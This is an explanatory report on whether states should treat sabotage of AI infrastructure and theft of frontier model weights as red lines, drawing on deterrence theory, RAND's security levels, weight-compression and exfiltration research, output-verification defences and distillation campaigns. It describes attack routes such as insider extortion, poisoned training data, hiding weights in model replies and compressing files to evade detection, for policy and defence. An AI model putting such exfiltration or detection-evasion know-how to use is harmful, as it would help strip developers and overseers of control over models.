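# Sabotage of AI Infrastructure and Theft of Model Weights as Red Lines Between States

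## What acts are in question, and what makes something a red line?

The most capable artificial intelligence systems at a given time, called frontier models, come from a few very large and expensive projects, most of them at companies in the United States and China. Governments increasingly see these projects as a source of military and economic power, which makes them targets. A rival state might steal a finished model or sabotage the computers and the process that produce one. A red line is an act that a state says or implies it will answer with a serious penalty, such as sanctions or military force. Whether states should treat the theft or sabotage of frontier AI as a red line, and whether they will, depends partly on how these projects work and how threats work.

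### The parts of a frontier AI project

A trained model is a very large file of numbers called weights, which start out roughly random. During training, the developer feeds data through the model, measures the error in its output, calculates which way to adjust each weight to reduce that error (the gradient), and makes the adjustment. A training run repeats this cycle for weeks or months. Afterward, anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model or alter it with further training.

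Training a frontier AI model takes many thousands of advanced chips, according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The chips have to work in step and constantly pass results to one another, so a fault in a few can delay or spoil the work of the rest. They sit in a data centre with heavy cooling and an industrial-scale power supply. Training also depends on staff, whose unpublished methods, code and know-how (known as algorithmic secrets) let a developer train a better model or train one more cheaply.

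Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe many of the ways in which a state might go after a rival's project: extorted insiders, poisoned data, corrupted weights, meddling with the software that handles faulty chips, attacks on cooling and power, and in the last resort missiles. Sorted by part, the openings look roughly like this:

| Part | What a spy can copy | What a saboteur can corrupt | What an attacker can destroy |
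|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Inventories and settings | Fault-handling software, so that chips fail more often | The chips themselves |
| Data centre | Plans and layouts | Cooling controls | Buildings and cooling plant |
| Power supply | Plans and layouts | Control systems | Power plants and lines |
| Training run | Code, data and logs | Training data and gradients | Progress since the last saved copy |
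| Weights | The whole file | The values in the file | Every stored copy, if the attacker can find them all |
| Staff know-how | Messages and documents | Very little | Very little, short of harming or driving off the staff |

Model weights, unlike a power station, can be copied. A thief can leave the original file untouched, so the owner may not notice the theft for a long time, if ever. A missile that destroys a data centre removes the developer's capacity to train the next model and to run the current one at scale, but it does not necessarily destroy the model, because the developer may keep the weights somewhere else.

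### Copying and damaging

Espionage copies information without taking it away from its owner, while sabotage degrades, interrupts or destroys its target. Weight theft is espionage by that test, and states have long spied on one another without treating every discovery as a reason to break off relations.

Hendrycks and colleagues nonetheless rank weight theft above ordinary spying. Their escalation ladder, an ordered list of hostile steps from mild to severe, starts with spying on developers' communications, devices and facilities. Weight theft is one rung up, alongside covert attacks that degrade training runs or make chips fail. Above that are open cyberattacks on data centres and power plants, then physical strikes, then wider hostilities. Ranking theft above spying makes some sense, because a spy who takes the weights gets a working copy of the model rather than just information about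 it. But theft leaves the owner's copy intact, while the other acts on that rung damage the owner's systems. A government that classes weight theft as sabotage has therefore gone part of the way towards justifying a harsher response.

The owner of an AI system often can't tell whether an intruder is stealing model weights or sabotaging the system. The break-in looks the same at the start, and an intruder with enough access to read a training system may also have enough to change it. Hendrycks and colleagues compare covert attacks on training to Stuxnet, the malicious software that quietly damaged Iran's uranium enrichment. Sabotage can also be overt, as when Iran struck data centres in the Gulf in 2026.

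### The four parts of a red line

*Assessing Red Lines in the US-China-Taiwan Trilateral Relationship*, a thesis held at Stanford, finds limited consensus on what "red line" means. Robinson, Diehl and Pack, in *Crossing the Red Line*, define it as a communication that names some behaviour and links it to a possible punishment. Altman and Miller, who study nuclear proliferation, likewise include threats of sanctions as well as threats of force. Tennant, Nolan and House, writing about cyberattacks, reserve the term for acts so serious that most would accept force as a lawful response. Weight theft would probably not qualify under that narrow definition, since few governments would accept force as a lawful response to it. The broader definition fits the subject better because sanctions are the more likely response.

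A usable red line then has four parts: an act, a threshold, a standard of proof and a penalty.

A red line has to prohibit an act that the other side can recognise and refrain from. Copying the weights of a frontier model is such an act, but "undermining our lead in AI" is too broad, since it would cover hiring away an engineer.

The threshold sets how much of an act a state will tolerate. Robinson and colleagues explain that states tend to draw nuclear red lines early, for example at the production of significant quantities of highly enriched uranium. A line at the finished weapon comes too late to stop a state from acquiring the means to build one, but an early line also catches states that may only want civilian nuclear power. In the late 1970s, the United States gave Taiwan three ultimatums over enrichment and reprocessing, activities well short of building a bomb. For weight theft, an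 early line would be the discovery of a foreign intruder in a developer's network, and a late one would be proof that a foreign government is running the stolen model. For sabotage, the threshold could fall anywhere from an hour's outage to a ruined training run or a burnt-out building.

The standard of proof matters more for sabotage and the theft of model weights than for an armed invasion. A state has to decide how sure it must be that the act took place, that it was deliberate, and that a particular government was responsible. Identifying the responsible government is called attribution.

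The penalty must be something the target does not already suffer. Robinson and colleagues give the example of Algeria, which traded heavily with the United States. Washington threatened sanctions in 1992 over a secret heavy-water reactor, and the threat was a major reason Algeria joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections. Against North Korea, which trades little, sanctions are mostly symbolic. A state need not specify the penalty. Biddle (2020), in *Coercion Theory*, notes that some vagueness can help a threat meant to prevent an act, unless it leaves the target confused about what to avoid.

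### Why threats work, and why they mostly don't

Biddle's essay introduces the ideas of Thomas Schelling, the economist whose *Arms and Influence* (1966) supplied most of the vocabulary. Coercion, in Schelling's sense, works by influencing an adversary's decisions, while brute force needs no decision from the adversary. Coercion takes two forms: deterrence, which threatens harm to keep an adversary from starting something, and compellence, which threatens or applies harm to make an adversary do something or stop.

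A state can deter an attack by punishment, which means making the attacker regret it even if it succeeds, or by denial, which means making the attack likely to fail. A government that threatens sanctions against whoever steals weights is deterring by punishment. A developer that keeps its weights on isolated machines, or saves a training run so often that an interruption loses only a few hours of work, is deterring by denial. Denial works even when nobody knows who the attacker is, but it can be extremely expensive. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that burying a large data centre underground could take three to five times as long as an ordinary build and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and insiders and hackers could still get in.

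Deterrence by punishment works only if the target believes the threat, and past threats have often failed. Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, reports estimates that American threats have succeeded 18, 29 or 31 percent of the time. Biddle cites a review of five studies in which compellence succeeded about 35 percent of the time. These figures probably make deterrence look worse than it is, because when no attack happens, nobody can be sure that the threat was the reason.

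Pauly blames much of the failure on a lack of assurances. A threat to punish a target for an act works only if it also implies a promise not to punish the target if it refrains. A target that expects to suffer either way has no reason to comply. Pauly describes an "assurance dilemma", in which the steps a state takes to make its threat believable tend to make its promise of restraint less believable. Targets also have reason to be suspicious because they often face several demands or several hostile governments at once, and they may fear that a concession will give away information and invite the next demand. American governments seem prone to neglect assurances. Pauly counts thirteen times as many threats as assurances in the US National Security Strategy documents since 1987.

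The same problem applies to AI. If one government already restricts another's access to advanced chips, and would continue to do so whatever its rival did, threatening chip restrictions as a penalty for weight theft accomplishes nothing. Pauly's remedy would be to tie a particular punishment to a particular demand and lift the punishment when the target meets that demand, even if other disputes continue. Another is for the accuser to share what it knows, so that the accused reveals nothing new by backing down, though an intelligence agency that wants to protect its sources will be reluctant to do this.

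### When sabotage is the offence and when it is the penalty

A government can draw a red line around its own country's AI projects by threatening sanctions or worse against anyone who steals the weights or wrecks a training run. It can also draw a red line against a rival's project by threatening to sabotage it if it comes too close to a system that would let its owner dominate everyone else. In this second case, the offence is the rival's project itself, and sabotage is the penalty. Hendrycks and colleagues argue for a standoff, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), built on threats of the second kind.

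Sabotage can be the act that a red line forbids or the response that a red line threatens, and this distinction matters throughout the subject. For example, one state might promise to answer any sabotage of its data centres with force, while its rival promises to sabotage any bid for AI dominance. Each threat might be sincere and seem reasonable to the state making it. But if the rival carried out its threat, it would commit the act that the first state had promised to answer with force.

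The two kinds of red line also call for opposite policies on defence. A state worried about theft and sabotage wants its developers to be as secure as possible, but a standoff based on threatened sabotage requires some weakness. Barnett and Scher point out that security must be good enough to keep weights from terrorists and criminals, yet poor enough that rival states can watch and interfere with one another's progress. That balance would be hard to achieve deliberately. Denial also has a different meaning in such a standoff. A threat to wreck a project before completion deters mainly by denial, because the would-be monopolist expects to end up with nothing, even though Hendrycks and colleagues model their idea on nuclear retaliation, which deters by punishment.

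A state that breaks into a data centre also looks more like the wrongdoer than a state that trains a large model, because it has acted against another state, while the state training the model has so far only built something at home. Robinson and colleagues describe the same difficulty with nuclear red lines, many of which forbid activities that the law allows.

A strike on a rival's unfinished AI project would normally be preventive, meaning that it aims to stop the rival growing stronger later. A pre-emptive attack responds to an attack that the attacker believes is imminent. Writers often use the two terms interchangeably (*Superintelligence Strategy* uses both for attacks on AI projects), but the difference affects how much time there is for talks and how strong the attacker's legal case is. Robinson and colleagues read the law of self-defence strictly and conclude that it covers neither,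 while other lawyers allow some room for pre-emption. Hendrycks and colleagues give two earlier examples of support for preventive attacks. Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and American officials in the early 1960s seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme.

### "Should" and "will"

Washington did not attack China's programme. A state can contemplate a red line, or even announce one, and then not act on it. Syria is the standard example. President Obama threatened retaliation if the Syrian government used chemical weapons. When it used them on a large scale at Ghouta, near Damascus, in the summer of 2013, the United States did not strike and instead pursued the removal of Syria's chemical arsenal. Lewis and Tertrais (2017) write in *The Thick Red Line* that, whether or not the policy was wise, Washington bungled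 its execution.

For AI, too, the question of whether a red line is wise should be kept separate from whether it is likely. A wise red line may be unlikely because the evidence is thin or the penalty would hurt the state imposing it, and an unwise one may be likely if leaders feel they can't let an insult pass. Guzansky observes in *Thin Red Lines* (2013) that a clear line constrains the side that draws it as well as the enemy, so announcing one changes the odds. Gould-Davies, in *Putin Has No Red Lines*, rejects the metaphor because it implies that a state has defined limits for others to discover. This is a fair warning against guessing at another government's breaking point, but it applies less to a government stating its own.

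### An invented case

Suppose a company in Arden, an imaginary country, is seven weeks into a ten-week training run. The model's error, which has been falling steadily, starts to fluctuate. The engineers restart from a saved copy of the weights, but the trouble returns. After a month they give up. Investigators discover that an outsider has been reading the staff's messages since the spring. They also find that a change to the software that takes faulty chips out of service has left some in use. Arden's intelligence service links the intruder, with moderate confidence, to a neighbouring state, Belmark.

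Reading the messages was espionage, and changing the software was sabotage if someone did it on purpose. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the outcomes of training runs are hard to predict even without bugs, which makes sabotage easier to hide. The same unpredictability can also make an engineer's mistake look like an attack.

Suppose Arden has promised to answer sabotage of a frontier training run with trade sanctions. The promise covers this act, and the threshold is met if Arden set it at the loss of a run, but not if Arden set it at physical damage. The proof is shaky, because moderate confidence about who the intruder was doesn't amount to moderate confidence that the intruder changed the software. Sanctions will discourage a second attempt only if Belmark trades with Arden and believes it can avoid them by behaving well. Meanwhile, the company can work on denial by checking its chips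 against one another and locking down the software.

Suppose also that Belmark's foreign minister had privately warned Arden a year earlier that his government would not tolerate a training run meant to automate AI research. Belmark then corrupted the software to punish Arden for the run. The attack was preventive, because Arden was not about to attack anyone. It was also a poor deterrent, because as long as Arden's engineers blamed a bug, nobody in Arden learned that the warning had been serious. Belmark could fix that by letting Arden find out who was responsible, but Arden would then know whom to punish.

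Arden's cabinet might conclude that it should impose sanctions but not do so, because its exporters object and its evidence would not convince an ally. Or it might impose them within days because it fears looking weak, and learn months later that the software change was an employee's botched update.

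## How could a frontier model's weights be stolen, and what would the thief gain?

Unlike Belmark's imagined intruder, who wanted to ruin a training run, an intruder who wants the finished model must reach the weights and get a very large file out before anyone notices. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 paper from the American research organisation RAND, gave developers and governments a common scale for how hard this is, and most discussion of the question uses its vocabulary.

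### The ways in

The researchers interviewed 32 people, including security staff at frontier AI companies, national security officials and specialists in insider threats. They listed 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories. Four categories are ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, stealing or guessing credentials, breaking the system that checks credentials, and bypassing the defences, for example by finding a spare copy of the weights on a poorly protected server. A fifth covers attacks specific to machine learning, including distillation, which trains a new model on the old one's outputs. The other four are eavesdropping and reaching into networks that have no internet connection; physical entry, up to armed break-in and military takeover; tampering with suppliers; and using insiders, either by bribing or extorting staff or by getting an agent hired.

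Attackers have already used the great majority of these methods against real targets of some kind. Defending against one family of methods does not protect against the others, so a company with excellent software security can still lose its weights to an employee. The experts RAND consulted judged eight of the 38 methods feasible only for the two strongest classes of attacker. They mostly agreed about what amateurs and criminals can do, but disagreed much more about states, the attackers a red line between states would have to deter.

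### Five security levels

RAND sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and defined a security level for each. A system at a given level can probably stop attackers of the matching class, although for the top level RAND claims only that this is plausible.

| Level | Attacker | Some of what the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try everyone at once | Standard commercial security products |
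| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers; guarded data centres; outside reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Restricted interfaces to the weights; two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies, which can run more than 100 a year | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four layers |
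| SL5 | The handful of operations that the most capable states put first | Weights on a fully isolated network, except in production use; eight layers |

In 2024 nobody could reach SL5, and RAND expected that reaching it would require help from national security agencies. The experts disagreed widely about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no defence would seriously hinder a top state.

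The scale covers only theft. It leaves out attacks such as poisoning training data, so reaching SL3 doesn't show that a developer can protect a training run from sabotage. Many of the measures would help against both theft and sabotage, though, which matters to anyone hoping to deter a rival by threatening to wreck its project.

### Where developers stand in 2026

Frontier developers don't publish their security level, so outsiders have to guess. *Security*, a talk on the website of the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, puts most of them at the end of SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. The newsletter *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts them broadly at SL3. Neither is an audit, but both imply that a capable state could probably take the weights from most developers if it tried hard enough.

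Anthropic introduced its current class of protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists preventing theft of the weights as one of their two purposes. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a list of dated goals last updated in October 2026, the company aims for strong protection against "most attackers" but declines to guarantee any particular level of protection against future ones.

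Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends security roughly at SL4 for every frontier developer whose models can automate the work of top research teams or replace the rare experts needed to design new biological or chemical weapons. The company doesn't promise to meet that standard on its own, arguing that a developer that paused to build its defences could fall behind less careful rivals, who would then set the pace of development. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that an earlier version of the policy did commit the company to pausing.

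Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could automate top-tier research as soon as early 2027, months before the July 2027 target for its main programme to harden internal systems. In May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built a prototype of its main workflows on an isolated network, mostly to learn how much isolation would reduce productivity, and it planned to move some of the systems that run its models into isolated environments soon. It had put less effort into the prototype's physical security.

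Experts interviewed for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) consistently reported that foreign states were targeting American AI. They ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets as the most important priority. Several of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing and audits to AI developers, and they disclose this conflict of interest. The conflict is a good reason to be cautious about the paper's advice on testing and audits, but a weaker reason to be cautious about its advice on deterrence, which Irregular doesn't sell.

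### Getting a terabyte out

The size of the file slows theft, which is one of the defender's few natural advantages. A model with one trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights), stored at one byte each, fills one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. Transferring it out takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits a second, or about 93 days at 1 megabit a second. Compressing the file fourfold cuts these times to under six hours and about 23 days.

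*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) investigates how much further compression could go. A thief can compress a model more than a developer who wants to run it cheaply, because the developer needs it to work straight away, while the thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with more training. The researchers compressed a small open model, Qwen2-1.5B, to 1.15 bits per parameter, then retrained it on about 0.01 percent as much text as its makers had used. It lost only 1.6 percent in accuracy on a standard multiple-choice exam. A model with random weights scored no better than guessing after the same retraining, so the knowledge must have come from the compressed file.

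They describe this as sixteenfold compression. It is actually about fourteenfold relative to 16 bits per parameter, and only about sevenfold relative to the one-byte model above, which is already half the size.

The larger figures are much less certain. Brown and colleagues suggest that a 70-billion-parameter model might shrink 160-fold, to 0.1 bits per parameter, but they infer this from how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals, and did not report repairing and testing such a model. They did test a 7-billion-parameter model at 1.52 bits, with much less retraining, and it scored 48.5 percent on the exam. That was well above the 34.0 percent achieved with an established compression method and the 25 percent or so expected from guessing, but well short of the smaller model's near-complete recovery.

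The paper also gives a formula for the risk of discovery. If the defender has a fixed chance *p* of noticing the theft each day, the thief's chance of finishing unnoticed in *T* days is (1 − *p*)^*T*. The table applies the formula to the trillion-parameter model, with *p* set at 5 percent for illustration.

| Storage | File size | Time at 100 megabits a second | Time at 1 megabit a second | Chance that the slower leak finishes unnoticed |
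|---|---|---|---|---|
| One byte per parameter | 1 terabyte | 22 hours | 93 days | Under 1% |
| Fourfold compression | 250 gigabytes | 5.6 hours | 23 days | 30% |
| 1.15 bits per parameter (tested on a small model) | 144 gigabytes | 3.2 hours | 13 days | 51% |
| 0.1 bits per parameter (speculative) | 12.5 gigabytes | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 94% |

Assuming a fixed daily chance of detection is crude, since a faster leak should be easier to spot. Still, the last column shows why compression matters so much to the defender. An attempt to leak the uncompressed weights would almost certainly fail, but it would have a roughly even chance of success if the weights were compressed as much as researchers have already demonstrated, provided that result carries over to much larger models.

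### Slowing the leak

A developer can't block all outgoing data, because customers pay for the model's replies. Someone who controls the machine that runs the model could therefore hide pieces of the weights inside replies that look normal. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking the replies with a separate, trusted machine. A language model picks each word partly at random, but the random numbers come from a known seed, so the trusted machine can rerun the model with the same prompt and seed and see whether the model would have produced that reply.

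Even untampered runs don't match perfectly, because hardware rounds numbers in slightly different ways, and a careful thief can hide information in those small differences. On an open model with 30 billion parameters, the check reduced the share of traffic that could carry stolen data to under 0.5 percent. For a one-terabyte model on a service that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day, the estimated time needed for theft would rise from about one day to more than 200.

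The 200-day figure doesn't allow for compression. Fourfold compression would cut it to 50 days, and sevenfold to about a month. The paper also gives the method's false alarm rate as under 1 percent in one place and 0.01 percent in another, a hundredfold difference in how many alarms staff would have to investigate. The method also covers only one way out, so it would not stop an employee from leaving with the weights on a drive.

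Anthropic, which employs a co-author of the paper, has built a prototype that checks live replies against a specific set of weights. A related step, signing all internal traffic of this kind, has so far caught one harmless glitch.

The experts in the 2024 study overwhelmingly favoured another measure, confidential computing, which uses special hardware to keep outsiders, including the owner of a rented machine, from reading what the machine is processing. Rented machines are a weak point, according to *CLOAKLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), because the developer controls its own software but not the surrounding hardware, and the weights sit unencrypted in the chips' memory while the model is in service. Confidential computing controls who can read that memory without encrypting the contents, and it adds roughly 10 to 20 percent to response times. *CLOAKLM* reports that most developers' systems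 run without it.

Other measures are inconvenient, and the experts disagreed about them. Some told RAND that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens. Others called that unnecessary or unworkable. They were just as sharply divided over capping the rate at which data can leave.

Brown and colleagues favour hiding a watermark in the weights, a cheap measure that would not prevent theft but would identify a stolen copy later. This could be quite valuable for a red line because it would help prove that a model running abroad came from a particular company. However, investigators would first have to obtain the suspect weights, and the watermark would not identify the thief.

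### What the thief has, and what is missing

A thief who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training it, which was reportedly $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. According to RAND, the thief then needs only chips and the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, which the thief may be able to work out from the weights.

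The thief then has a working model that nobody else can monitor or switch off. The owner's request filters, account bans and investigations don't cover the stolen copy. The copy is still trained to refuse dangerous requests, but the thief can train it further to weaken those refusals or to adapt it for intelligence analysis or weapons work.

The value of stolen weights depends on how many chips the thief has to run them. RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the pieces of words that models process and produce. At that price, a billion tokens cost less than $5,000, which an intelligence service could easily afford. Giving 100 million people ten pages of text a day would cost up to about $1.2 billion a year. The estimate dates from 2024 and today's models differ, but a state short of chips could probably still use a stolen model for espionage or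 hacking long before it could build an industry on it.

The stolen file also doesn't include the next model, which the developer keeps working on after the theft, or the people who will make it. The weights do reveal some of the methods used to make the stolen model, as *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out, but most of a developer's algorithmic secrets are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads.

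### How quickly the copy loses value

From 2012 to 2023, the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. If that pace continues, stealing a model will save a thief half as much computation after eight months and an eighth as much after two years. A training run that costs $200 million today would cost about $25 million in two years, assuming chip prices stay the same.

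Open-weight models, which anyone can download, put a firmer limit on the thief's advantage. Once one of them matches the stolen model, the thief has little that it couldn't have downloaded for free. Suppose a leak begins on the day a model is released and takes 93 days. If open-weight models catch up four months after the release, the thief's advantage lasts less than a month, and if they take a year, it lasts about nine months. Slowing a leak can therefore be nearly as good as stopping it. Rinberg and colleagues note that a leak lasting months or years may deliver a model that is no longer worth having.

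Some of the stolen weights' value lasts longer. While the owner still has the model in service, a thief can search its own copy for weaknesses and exploit them against the owner's customers. Any harm from early use also remains after the weights have lost value. A state that needed a year to establish who took the weights could still punish the theft and perhaps discourage another, but the thief would already have had most of the benefit.

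A thief would gain more from stealing a model's weights if models learn to do AI research. The stolen copy would then do some of the work that today's thief lacks the staff for, and could help build its own successor. The owner would presumably be using the same model for the same purpose, with more chips, so the thief might still fall behind. But the theft could bring a rival most of the way to the frontier, which would give a government a much stronger reason to treat it as more than ordinary spying.

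### The public record

RAND counts one case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly: a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak in January 2024. Neither is a known case of one state stealing from another. The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment written for governments, found no publicly confirmed theft of frontier weights as of December 2025, and none seems to have become public since.

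The closest incident to weight theft in 2026 was unauthorised use of Anthropic's models. In April, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and had used models outside their assigned work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the episode from the company's risk report. The models included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, which was exposed for about two weeks. Nobody took any weights, by Anthropic's account, and the company contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. It could do so because the model was still running on machines it controlled, which would not be true of a stolen copy.

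The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that no state has succeeded. Most intrusions by the most persistent groups go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the great majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A victim may also keep a theft quiet to protect its reputation or its sources, and other states would then see neither the theft nor any penalty for it.

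## How does stealing weights differ from stealing methods or copying outputs?

American officials accused Chinese companies of stealing American models through much of 2026. They mostly meant distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs and doesn't require a break-in. Nobody has publicly confirmed that one state stole another's frontier weights. A developer can also lose its algorithmic secrets to a hacker or to an engineer who changes jobs. Any of these losses can help a rival catch up, but the differences between them matter to a government deciding what to punish.

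| | Weight theft | Theft of algorithmic secrets | Adversarial distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Copy the weight file from a server, or get an insider to do it | Copy code and documents, or get staff to pass them on | Send a model huge numbers of prompts through fake accounts and keep the answers |
| Break-in? | Yes, unless an insider abuses their access | Sometimes | Usually not; the taker is a customer, often under a false name |
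| What the taker gets | The whole model as it stood that day | Ways to train later models better or more cheaply | Examples of how the model behaves, mostly in a few chosen skills |
| Proof | Traces of the intrusion, or a watermark in the suspect copy | Copied files; without them, theft looks like independent discovery | The victim's own logs, which don't reveal how the taker used the answers |
| US law broken | Computer-fraud and trade-secret law | Trade-secret law | Terms of service; the rest is uncertain |
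| Lawful counterpart | Downloading an open-weight model | Hiring staff, reading papers, working the method out | Distilling one's own model, or someone else's with permission |

### Copied answers and American law

American law covers weight theft fairly easily, since weights may qualify as a trade secret and breaking into a server is itself a crime. Distillation is harder to cover. In *Learning or Extraction?*, Tiwari (2026) finds problems with all the obvious legal theories.

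Copyright requires a human author, as a federal appeals court held in 2025, so it doesn't protect machine-written answers. Trade-secret law requires secrecy, and any customer can get a commercial model's answers. One precedent that might help is *Compulife v. Newman*, in which the defendants had hired a hacker to collect 43 million insurance quotes from a public website. The court accepted that the whole database could be a trade secret even though anyone could look up a single quote, and that collecting quotes by bot on that scale could be improper. Judges would have to stretch this reasoning to cover a model whose owner sells the answers.

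Contract law is the most direct tool against copying outputs, because the big developers' terms forbid customers to train competing models on them. But those terms bind only the customers who accepted them, so a company that buys outputs from a broker may not have broken any contract.

Tiwari also sees limits in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking statute. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) presents the statute as a bit more promising in cases where someone used fraudulent credentials to get around access restrictions. Even so, American prosecutors would struggle to enforce an indictment against somebody in China.

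### Why a method can be worth more than a model

A stolen model starts losing value as soon as the thief has it, but a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains until everyone else catches up. Suppose a secret method halves the computation needed to reach a given level of performance. A developer planning to spend $1 billion on training could save $500 million, or spend the full amount and get a model that would otherwise have cost $2 billion to train.

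A stolen method would be especially valuable to a country short of chips. An October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis, cited by Just Security, found that the United States controlled about 74 percent of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China about 14 percent, a ratio of a little over five to one. If only American developers knew the method in the example, the effective ratio would be more than ten to one. A Chinese developer who stole the method and shared it at home would restore the original ratio.

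A thief who steals a method still has to train a model, so the method is of little use without chips, data and skilled staff. Stolen weights are useful as soon as they are running. A state with many chips should therefore prefer to steal methods, while a state with few should prefer weights.

Methods also spread when employees change jobs. An engineer who joins a competitor brings years of experience of what worked, what failed and what wasn't worth trying. Trade-secret law forbids the engineer to disclose specific secrets but allows the use of general skills, and the boundary between the two is blurry. California, where several leading developers have their headquarters, generally refuses to enforce contracts that stop staff from joining a competitor. Theft is easier to prosecute when someone copies files. Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, did so, and a jury convicted him of stealing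 AI trade secrets.

A state would probably struggle to draw a red line around know-how itself. A rival that suddenly trains models more cheaply may have stolen a method, hired someone who knew it, read about it or discovered it, and the resulting models could look much the same in every case. A red line against breaking into a developer's network to copy its research would be more workable, because investigators can look for a break-in.

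### How distillation works

To distil a rival's model, a developer first picks an ability to copy, such as fixing software bugs, and writes thousands of prompts that call for it. The developer sends these to the rival's stronger model, called the teacher, and saves the answers. It then discards the bad ones, for example by running the code or having another model grade it. The prompts and remaining answers become training data for the developer's own model, the student.

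The training uses the same process of measuring errors and adjusting weights that produced the student in the first place. Models write one token at a time, and the student's error on a teacher's answer is

L = −Σ log *q*(*y*ₜ)

where *q*(*y*ₜ) is the probability that the student gave to the teacher's *t*-th token, having seen the prompt and all the earlier tokens. If the student gave the teacher's choice a 10 percent chance, that token adds about 2.3 to the error (using natural logarithms). If training raises the chance to 50 percent, it adds only about 0.7. Repeated over many answers, this makes the student more likely to respond as the teacher would.

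A developer distilling its own model can also use the probabilities that the teacher model assigned to all the words it didn't output, which carry much more information than the text alone. An outsider generally gets only the finished text, but useful distillation doesn't always take much of it. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, which reports a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other records, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model. They translated these with a cheaper OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to train a 72-billion-parameter model from Alibaba.

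The teacher can also grade the student's answers. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek had Claude, Anthropic's model, provide such scores. DeepSeek also asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind an answer it had already given and write it out step by step. This reasoning is valuable training data because it gives the student a worked solution to imitate.

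### How much of the finished model comes from the teacher?

The number of exchanges is weak evidence of how much the copied answers contributed to the student model. The victim can count the prompts and answers, but it can't see how many the other developer threw away, or what else went into the student. To measure the contribution properly, someone would have to train the same model twice, with and without the copied answers, and compare the results. Only the accused company could do that, and it has little reason to publish what it finds. Similar phrasing is also weak evidence, since the internet is now full of text that American models wrote, and a developer may collect it by accident.

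Pretraining builds a model's basic abilities and takes most of the computation, while post-training refines how it handles particular tasks. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says that blocking distillation mainly hurts post-training for intermediate releases, whereas cutting off computing power hurts the large pretraining runs behind flagship models.

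People with inside knowledge disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones, and both sides have an interest in their answer. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

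Some of the best evidence of how much distillation helps comes from American companies' efforts to make it harder. The Chinese developer Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November 2026 but missed the date. One person familiar with the matter partly blamed increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This suggests that copied answers had contributed substantially to Z.AI's model development. But the claim comes from one anonymous source, and Z.AI also faced new limits on its access to chips. That same month, the company released a smaller model that it says matches much larger ones because of a new design.

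### February to June 2026: accusations without sanctions

Suspicions about DeepSeek go back to 2024, when Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to it extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's service. In February 2026, OpenAI wrote to a House committee that it had seen evidence of continuing attempts by DeepSeek to distil American models, including by "new, obfuscated methods" (quoted in Defense One, 2026). On 23 February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

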